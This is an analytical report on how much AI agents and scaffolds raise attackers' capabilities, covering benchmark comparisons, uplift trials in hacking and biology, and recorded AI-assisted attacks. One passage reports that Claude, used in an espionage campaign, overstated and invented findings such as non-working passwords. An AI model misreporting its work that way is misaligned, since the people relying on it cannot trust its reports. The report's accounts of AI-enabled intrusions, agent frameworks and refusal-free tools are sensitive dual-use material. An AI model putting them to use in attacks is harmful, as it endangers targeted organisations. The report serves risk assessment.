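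Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, which matches the range AISI cites in its elicitation protocol. But these figures are now dated, and they never measured wrappers alone, because many of the techniques involved further training of the model. Davidson and colleagues also couldn't calculate a gain for many scaffolds, because a bare model couldn't do the task. They took their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate.

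The gains also depended heavily on the task. A model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine had a gain above 20 on maths and factual questions, but no significant gain on translation. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on more recent models, as one would expect if training was already making the prompt less necessary.

### Where the gap has narrowed

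The gain from a more elaborate wrapper has shrunk most clearly in software repair. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Moving from the minimal wrapper mini-SWE-agent to the more elaborate OpenHands added 13.6 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain also shrinks on the log-odds scale, from about 0.57 to 0.25, so the 100% ceiling on scores doesn't explain the decline.

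Minimal scaffolds have become much more effective. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the bugs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, developers' own scaffolds scored only 2–4 points above the best open-source ones, but GPT-5's margin was about 7 points.

METR, a research non-profit, tested the claim more directly in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sceptics suspected that its general-purpose scaffolds understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned their coding agents for their own models. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.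 It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals.

METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It looked for technical faults where the coding agents had done much worse, corrected some scoring errors and checked for cheating. It then estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

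This is good evidence that the developers' tuning added little for these two models on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering, because METR compared competent scaffolds with one another. Its preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each coding agent with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. Also, people mostly use coding agents interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. METR thinks that minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could improve their results moderately.

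### Where it has not

Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high on CORE-Bench when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, instead of CORE-Agent. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The researchers who run it had built CORE-Agent as a standard scaffold to compare models fairly. In December 2025 they published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after another researcher told them how much better the model did with Claude Code.

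| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 looked worse than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but in Claude Code it was better by about 36 points (78% against 42%). The researchers later corrected grading errors and raised the 78% to 95%, but they made those corrections for the Claude Code runs, so the fair comparison uses the original 78%.

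A controlled experiment also found large differences between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before starting. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

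| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Within the Claude family, the prediction held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test, answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. But GPT-5.5 did about equally well in every scaffold.

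The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. The table also leaves out runs that a software fault disrupted, and counting those as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Most importantly, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs, which removed one of the main abilities that developers have trained into recent models. A scaffold that makes a model plan may add much less when the model already plans as it reasons.

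Hu and colleagues found that whether wrappers matter more or less as models improve depends on the task. They ran ten open-weight models, also without reasoning modes, in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full coding product. On a set of software bugs, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek's models, OpenCode helped the mid-range models most and added only 0.6 points for the strongest. But on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a program from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

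One explanation is that developers have trained heavily on bug repair, a popular benchmark task, so newer models need less help with it. Large projects give a scaffold more to organise, but a weak model may not be able to use that help. If training explains the pattern, the gap would close first on the tasks that developers measure most. It could last longer on tasks that offenders may want done but that developers have deliberately not trained models to do.

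### Why a scaffold fits one model and not another

Models have different habits, and a scaffold that suits one model can stop another from finishing. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra swapped places in the ranking when the scaffold changed. The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds. The models started 180 of 192 responses to errors without prompting. Success usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the error in a form the model could use.

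The lean scaffold PI, for example, sets no time limit on commands, so if a command hangs, the model receives nothing and waits. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands and did well in PI. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, ran an image-editing command without a limit and stayed stuck until the task's 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in a scaffold called openJiuwen, but that scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout to the model. Kimi then identified the problem and finished the task in a total of 11 minutes.

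Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action. This happened 48 times when Kimi kept leaving out a required part of an edit. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. A better model may therefore need different support rather than less support.

The CORE-Bench researchers suggest that Opus 4.5 may have done so well in Claude Code because training can make a model fit a particular scaffold. They also suggest that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped older models but got in the way of a more capable one. They did not test either explanation. Tuning by the developer doesn't guarantee the best fit. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was never GPT-6 Astra's best.

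An offender who builds a specialised scaffold may therefore have to rework it for each new model. But an ordinary coding agent that anyone can download can also fit the model well, and an offender who uses one benefits from the developer's work for free.

### How many months of progress is a scaffold worth?

One way to compare scaffolds with new models is to ask how long an offender would have to wait for model progress to bring the same gain. If a scaffold lengthens the tasks that a model can complete at a given level of reliability, the calculation is:

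**months gained = doubling time × log₂(new task length / old task length)**

The doubling time is how long it takes for the length of tasks new models can complete to double. In February 2026, AISI estimated it at 4.7 months for cyber tasks, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. METR's latest figure, for mostly software tasks, is about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

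Suppose a hypothetical scaffold lets an open-weight model complete three-hour cyber tasks as reliably as it completed one-hour tasks before. Tripling the task length is about 1.58 doublings, so the scaffold's gain equals 5.7 months of model progress at METR's rate, or 7.4 months at AISI's.

That is roughly how far closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In this example, an offender using GLM-5.3 with the scaffold would about match one using the best closed model in a plain scaffold.

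The example holds only if the scaffold helps as much on long tasks as on short ones and the closed model stays in its plain scaffold. If the closed model gained equally from the better scaffold, its lead would return. The doubling times must also describe current progress in hacking. AISI's figure predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both beat the trend, and faster model progress would make the same scaffold worth fewer months. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index of benchmark scores rather than task lengths, so the match is approximate.

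It is uncertain how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack. AISI couldn't tell whether the model stalled in the long attack because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. A better scaffold would be more likely to help with planning than with hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

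A model that is months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

A larger token budget can help more than the invented scaffold. A twentyfold larger budget raised AISI's estimate for a leading model from 2-hour to 14-hour cyber tasks, a gain worth about 10 to 13 months of progress by the same formula. Users of closed models can buy larger budgets too, so this doesn't remove their lead.

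On software repair, a scaffold's advantage can shrink in points without shrinking in months of model progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold with extra tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.6 points with Claude 4 Opus. But scores with mini-SWE-agent were also rising more slowly. Claude 4 Sonnet came out about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 12.1 points higher, while Claude Opus 4.5 came out six months after Claude 4 Opus and scored 9.2 points higher. At those rates, the better scaffold's advantage was equivalent to about 2.6 months of progress for the older model and 3.7 months for the newer one. These leaderboard scores are too few to establish a trend.

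## Do people gain more from an agent than from a chatbot?

Beginners probably gain more from an agent than from a chatbot when the whole task takes place on a computer, because an agent carries out most of the steps that a chatbot leaves to the user. But the main human trials in security and biology didn't compare similar beginners using the same model as a chatbot and as an agent, so they can't show how large the difference is.

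### RAND's trial and its follow-up

AISI commissioned RAND's study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI tools. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges forming a complete operation. The AI group used leading 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as chatbots.

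On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, so even the larger figure is weak evidence. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those results can't show whether the chatbot gave no help or some help but not enough.

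Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some basic skills and a reason to keep going. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. AI may also have changed who finished, so these speeds may not compare similar people.

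Half of the AI group had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of the group) needed at least three follow-ups.

RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

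Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that technical users failed to complete in eight hours with a chatbot. That is plausible, but no novice took part in the follow-up. Working around a hung process is easy for a security researcher but may not be for someone who has never used a command line. The times and costs may also be slightly too low for a fresh target, because one model used progress that another had already made on the same system.

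### The comparisons RAND did not make

RAND's follow-up study differed from its trial in four ways. It used newer models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and a researcher who mostly watched instead of a participant who did the work. It also measured whether the system could succeed at all, rather than what share of people succeeded.

| Models | Set-up | Person's role | Did RAND test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
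| None | No AI tools | Participant does the work | Yes |
| 2025 | Chatbot | Participant does the work | Yes |
| 2025 | Agent | Novice gives it the task | No |
| 2026 | Chatbot | Novice does the work | No |
| 2026 | Agent | Novice gives it the task | No |
| 2026 | Agent | Researcher gives it the task and deals with hung processes | Yes |

RAND's results are compatible with either the scaffold or the better models making most of the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of novices finish a chain with the 2025 models in a chatbot and 90% finish it with the 2026 models in an agent. If 80% would have finished with the 2025 models in an agent, the scaffold made most of the difference. If only 30% would have, but 80% would have finished with the 2026 models in a chatbot, the better models made most of the difference.

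A useful missing test would be to run the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges. RAND could do this without participants if those models are still available. The 2026 version cost less than $20, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Tests by the security company Forescout have the same problem. In 2025 it tested 50 models, mostly by exchanging messages with them, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. A year later it put eight newer models in a coding agent, and four of them wrote a working exploit for the simpler of two tasks. Forescout also chose the newer models partly because their predecessors had done well, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

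One of Forescout's results favors the chatbot over the agent. On the harder exploit task, Gemini 3 Pro failed as an agent, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded with a researcher relaying its instructions. Forescout suggests that the researcher had corrected small errors that would otherwise have made the older model fail. A single task can't establish that, but replacing a person with a scaffold does remove the person's useful corrections as well as their mistakes.

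### The same models in a chat and in an agent

A study of a university hacking competition comes closer to separating the model from the way people use it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors, who had 24 hours to solve 17 new challenges. The researchers gave these 41 a chat assistant that offered three Claude models, and separately ran the same models in four autonomous agents. One of the models, Opus 4.1, was also in RAND's trial.

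Each agent had up to three attempts at each challenge. The table shows how many of the 17 it solved:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours and using roughly $95 in model fees. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The two agents built specifically for capture-the-flag tasks did worse, and Tang and colleagues blame the agents' restrictive tools.

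Sonnet 4.5 solved three challenges in the worst agent and 12 in the best, while Haiku 3.5 solved three in the best agent. Improving both the model and the agent produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from improving each alone, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds, although the test had only 17 challenges.

The chat logs help explain why people got less from the same models. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the model to solve it. Participants then tended to do by hand what a scaffold does automatically, running whatever the model suggested and pasting the output back, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the model's suggested commands.

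Skill at using AI made a large difference. Participants with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. The less experienced group also ran into 91% of the refusals and similar safeguard errors. The autonomous agents didn't have the same trouble. Some of the refusals in RAND's trial may also have come from the way people phrased their requests.

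The comparison between a chatbot and an agent was still imperfect. The chat assistant had some tools and a database of security knowledge, so it was more than a plain chatbot. The human teams brought their own knowledge, and the leaderboard could include people outside the study. The researchers also didn't give any of the autonomous agents to a beginner. But the results make it likely that RAND's participants would have done better with an agent built on the same models.

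### AI-written code and AI-assisted teams

Finished code helps beginners less than one might expect. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", attackers with little skill who rely on other people's programs. The team built a benchmark of eight simple attack tasks, each divided into steps to measure partial progress. Most of the ten models tested wrote functionally complete code.

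In a trial with 38 novices and 101 attempts, participants who had AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). One step may be a large part of a short task. Even so, the modest gain suggests that many novices had trouble using code that was basically sound. An agent could help by running the code and correcting it.

The evidence for any gain is also somewhat fragile. When Che and colleagues compared results task by task, they estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with AI-written code would outperform one without it. The interval, 46% to 72%, included an even chance.

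Weaker participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits RAND's larger estimate for novices. But if the researchers ranked participants by their unassisted results, part of the improvement could be due to chance, because people who do badly on one test often do better on the next even without help.

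A much larger competition suggests bigger gains, but its AI and human-only teams were not comparable. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams. They competed on 36 challenges over three days in November 2025. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

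Hack The Box reported that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, so a challenge that very few human teams solved can raise the average a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams solved 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

Teams chose whether to enter with an agent, and setting one up takes skill, so the AI teams may have been better hackers to begin with. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports stronger evidence of this from a later Hack The Box event, where 17 of the top 25 teams had agents although agent accounts made up only 2.7% of all accounts. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't show the agents put those teams near the top.

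The advantage of AI teams shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box reads this as a sign that agents help elite hackers less. That may be right, but the sample is small, since the top 5% of 120 AI teams would be only six teams.

It's also unclear whether AI made ordinary teams faster. Hack The Box's report puts AI teams 43% ahead on speed, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. A Hack The Box press release says lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. For each challenge, the report's speed figures count only the teams that solved it.

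Hack The Box sells security training, and its report recommends more training. More importantly, the competition had no separate group of teams using chatbots, so even a fair version would have measured what agents add to unaided hackers rather than what they add beyond a chatbot.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Chatbots gave beginners a large advantage on biology questions they could answer on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and worked either with several 2025 models or with ordinary internet resources only.

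The study reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices with models had not necessarily caught up with them.

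Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On another set of biology questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. The novices often failed to get the best available answer from the models, or got it and didn't accept it. They would have scored higher with a wrapper that passed on the model's answer unchanged.

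Novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, so people did add something. But the novices could also search the web, and a few discovered that the questions were available online. Models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, probably because the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. People without models therefore had a much better alternative to AI, which left less room for uplift.

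The results were very different in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The novices worked without human guidance, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

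Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Neither this difference nor those on the individual tasks were statistically significant. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

These results don't rule out useful uplift. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but both were far lower. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the models could have helped moderately or slightly reduced success.

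People with models did get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. This resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. In both cases, beginners with a chatbot made a better start, but most still couldn't finish.

Earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with 30 experts and a laboratory trial with eight people. Neither found clear evidence of uplift.

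### What software cannot do in a laboratory

The two main biology studies used models of roughly the same generation, so better models don't explain why only one found a large gain. But the tasks differed. People following laboratory instructions need steady hands, clean technique and the ability to notice when cells look unhealthy, none of which they need to answer biology questions in writing. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

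Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial seem to have noticed this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models increasingly believed they were missing out. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

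Better tools around the models could have helped with some of the work. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and an agent with specialist software might have caught those errors. Also, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and a better interface might have prompted them to show the model what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not an estimate of the effect of adding such tools.

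But no software can supply a laboratory. The trial gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials and safety training, and participants did not have to buy supplies or set up the equipment. It also split the workflow into separate tasks that they did not have to combine. A real offender would face all of these obstacles. Automated laboratory machines could replace some of the manual work, but someone would have to obtain them, keep them running and notice when they failed.

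### Who gains from which wrapper

The most direct comparisons of agents with simpler tools come from ordinary programming. *Code with Me or for Me* (2025) compared coding agents with copilots, which suggest code while the developer stays in charge. With an agent, developers' work was on average 35% more likely to be correct and took about half as much of their time. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built part of a website using either an agent or a chatbot, and those with the chatbot had to write the code themselves. The agent users finished the first task more accurately but understood the result much less, and they did little better than the chatbot users when they had to extend it.

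An offender may not need to understand an attack that works the first time. Understanding matters more in a continuing operation, because defenders change their systems and tools stop working. A beginner then needs either an agent that can solve the new problem or a seller who will solve it, as exploit-kit sellers did for their customers. This may help explain why beginners on cybercrime forums still complained about poor results after coding agents became popular there.

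Experts can get a lot from a chatbot because they know what to tell it and can spot a bad answer. An agent mostly saves them time, but they can also help it when it gets stuck. After the university competition, the developers of the proprietary agent had it retry the five challenges it had failed, with occasional help from them. It solved two, which would have been enough to move it from second place to first. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, so a person told it to study the code instead.

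Experience also affected who benefited in a business setting. *Beyond Black Boxes* compared an agent system, an ordinary chatbot and no AI in a randomised experiment with 976 managers. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident.

For a beginner, an agent is probably much more useful than a chatbot for attacks that it can carry out and check by itself. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports, based on recovered chat logs, that hackers of all skill levels are now using coding agents. In biology, a chatbot or an agent may help a beginner plan and get started, but the physical work would limit how much either could help.

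Packaging adds less when a plain request to an ordinary agent is enough. Sperisen and colleagues see installing and running Claude Code as one of the few remaining obstacles for non-technical users, and point out that a chatbot can help with that too. A criminal seller could still offer an agent that doesn't refuse, or support for customers whose attacks stop working. But a seller who offered only easier prompts would be competing with ordinary agents that already require very little from their users.

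## What do recorded AI-assisted attacks show?

In recorded attacks, people have used ordinary commercial models and mostly public hacking tools to break into many organisations. These cases don't show how many of the break-ins the same people would have managed without AI. The published reports also don't separate what the model added from what the software built around it added.

The same five questions are useful for each case: which model the attacker used, what tools were built around it, what the attacker already knew, what the AI did, and whether the attack would have happened without AI. The reports describe at length what the AI did but contain much less information on the last question.

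### Two campaigns from 2025

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies and healthcare providers. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the criminal used or whether anyone paid.

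The criminal ran Claude Code on a version of Linux that comes with standard security tools, and wrote a standing instruction file with preferred attack methods, a checklist for new networks and rules for choosing targets. The AI scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins and disguised malware. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand.

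The instruction file suggests that the criminal already knew a good deal about hacking. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions. But three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described humans as "very much in the loop" in this earlier kind of operation.

That second report describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The group built a framework in which several copies of Claude Code worked together, using mostly open-source security tools. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

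That figure is a share of the work, which is different from uplift. A conventional scanning program also does nearly all the work of checking a million internet addresses, but an attacker who lost it could use another one. To estimate uplift, we would need to know what this group could have done with its usual staff and tools.

Sceptics can reasonably point to the failure rate. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results carefully. If "a handful" means five, the success rate was about 17%, which is hard to interpret without the group's success rate before it used AI. A spy agency might also be happy with five break-ins out of 30, since the organisations breached included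 major technology companies and government agencies.

Anthropic concludes from the group's use of open-source tools that hacking ability increasingly comes from coordinating existing resources. Claude and the group's framework both contributed to that coordination, and the campaign doesn't show how well either would have worked without the other, so it doesn't establish that the system matters more than the model. Researchers could remove parts of Incalmo and run it again, which nobody can do with a real campaign that has ended.

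### An attacker who left the files behind

The most detailed record of failure comes from an attacker, either one person or a small group, who left the operation's plans, notes and code on a public server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker tried commonly reused passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, without exploiting a software flaw.

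The attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, which AWS doesn't name. The models planned the attacks and wrote many of the tools, which the attacker combined with ordinary open-source hacking software. In several organisations, the attacker then stole the complete database of login credentials.

The operation mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. According to the attacker's notes, targets had installed security updates, closed the connections the attacks needed or used a different operating system. AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium and says the AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when conditions differed or debug an exploit that failed. When a target was well protected, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

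This resembles the trial in which many novices struggled to use AI-written code that was basically sound. A better agent might have corrected some of the errors for the attacker, but it couldn't have exploited a flaw the victim had already fixed.

AWS believes that an operation this large would previously have needed a bigger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the custom tools but less so for the first step, guessing passwords, because an attacker without AI could have used scripts that existed long before language models. AI probably made a bigger difference to what the attacker did after getting in.

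### Agents in 2026

By 2026, attackers no longer had to build a framework like the Chinese group's from scratch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffold. Several of the operations it describes used these frameworks or programs based on them. This is good evidence that frameworks spread quickly, but the models also improved during those months, so either change could explain the rise in attacks by small groups.

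In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist ran Claude with stolen access keys, in a framework that managed several agents and had them check findings from different AI models. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it on at least four sites. The activist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.

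Unusually, Anthropic gives the number of targets as well as the number of successes. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. Anthropic presents this as AI closing the gap between a low-level activist and a professional group, but it says little about how skilled the activist already was.

Anthropic knows more about the operators in another case. Two of them were computing students at a Chinese university, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The group had private laboratory copies of security products, so it could have Claude look for flaws, write exploits and test them until they worked. AI agents work best with this kind of feedback loop. One workflow, aimed at network appliances, produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group's members also had relevant training, so this isn't a case of AI turning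 complete beginners into exploit developers.

A Russian espionage group used AI agents to automate a service that criminals previously bought from crypter sellers. When a security product recognised the group's malware, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. People mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' written instructions. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known state-backed hacking group, so it could probably have done this without AI, though more slowly and with more staff.

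Anthropic found that all these hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable or Mythos models. This shows that a serious attack doesn't require the best model available. But another criminal wanted a better model, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, all without success. Like the high price of the exploit kit Cool, these attempts suggest that some offenders want better technology even when good tools are already available.

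Google's reports add cases involving models from other companies. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to use a newly discovered flaw against many victims at once. The flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but only if they already had a valid password. Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the attack.

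Google also saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 past software flaws. Google says the add-on can steer a model towards errors it might otherwise miss, but reports no test of this. Some of the penetration-testing scaffolds that Peng and colleagues studied performed better when the researchers removed a similar database.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompts to teams of autonomous agents. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google found one such system, exploit_agent, on an exposed server. Exploit_agent analyzed software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then created attacks on computers without those updates. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google didn't disclose how many attacks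 had succeeded. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale."

### The Binance theft

No one has shown that AI contributed much to the largest theft in these reports. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the exchange's account. In June an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with, and in September a software engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fake job. On 20 October the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take control of two more developers' computers. Nine days later they used one of those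 computers to start the theft.

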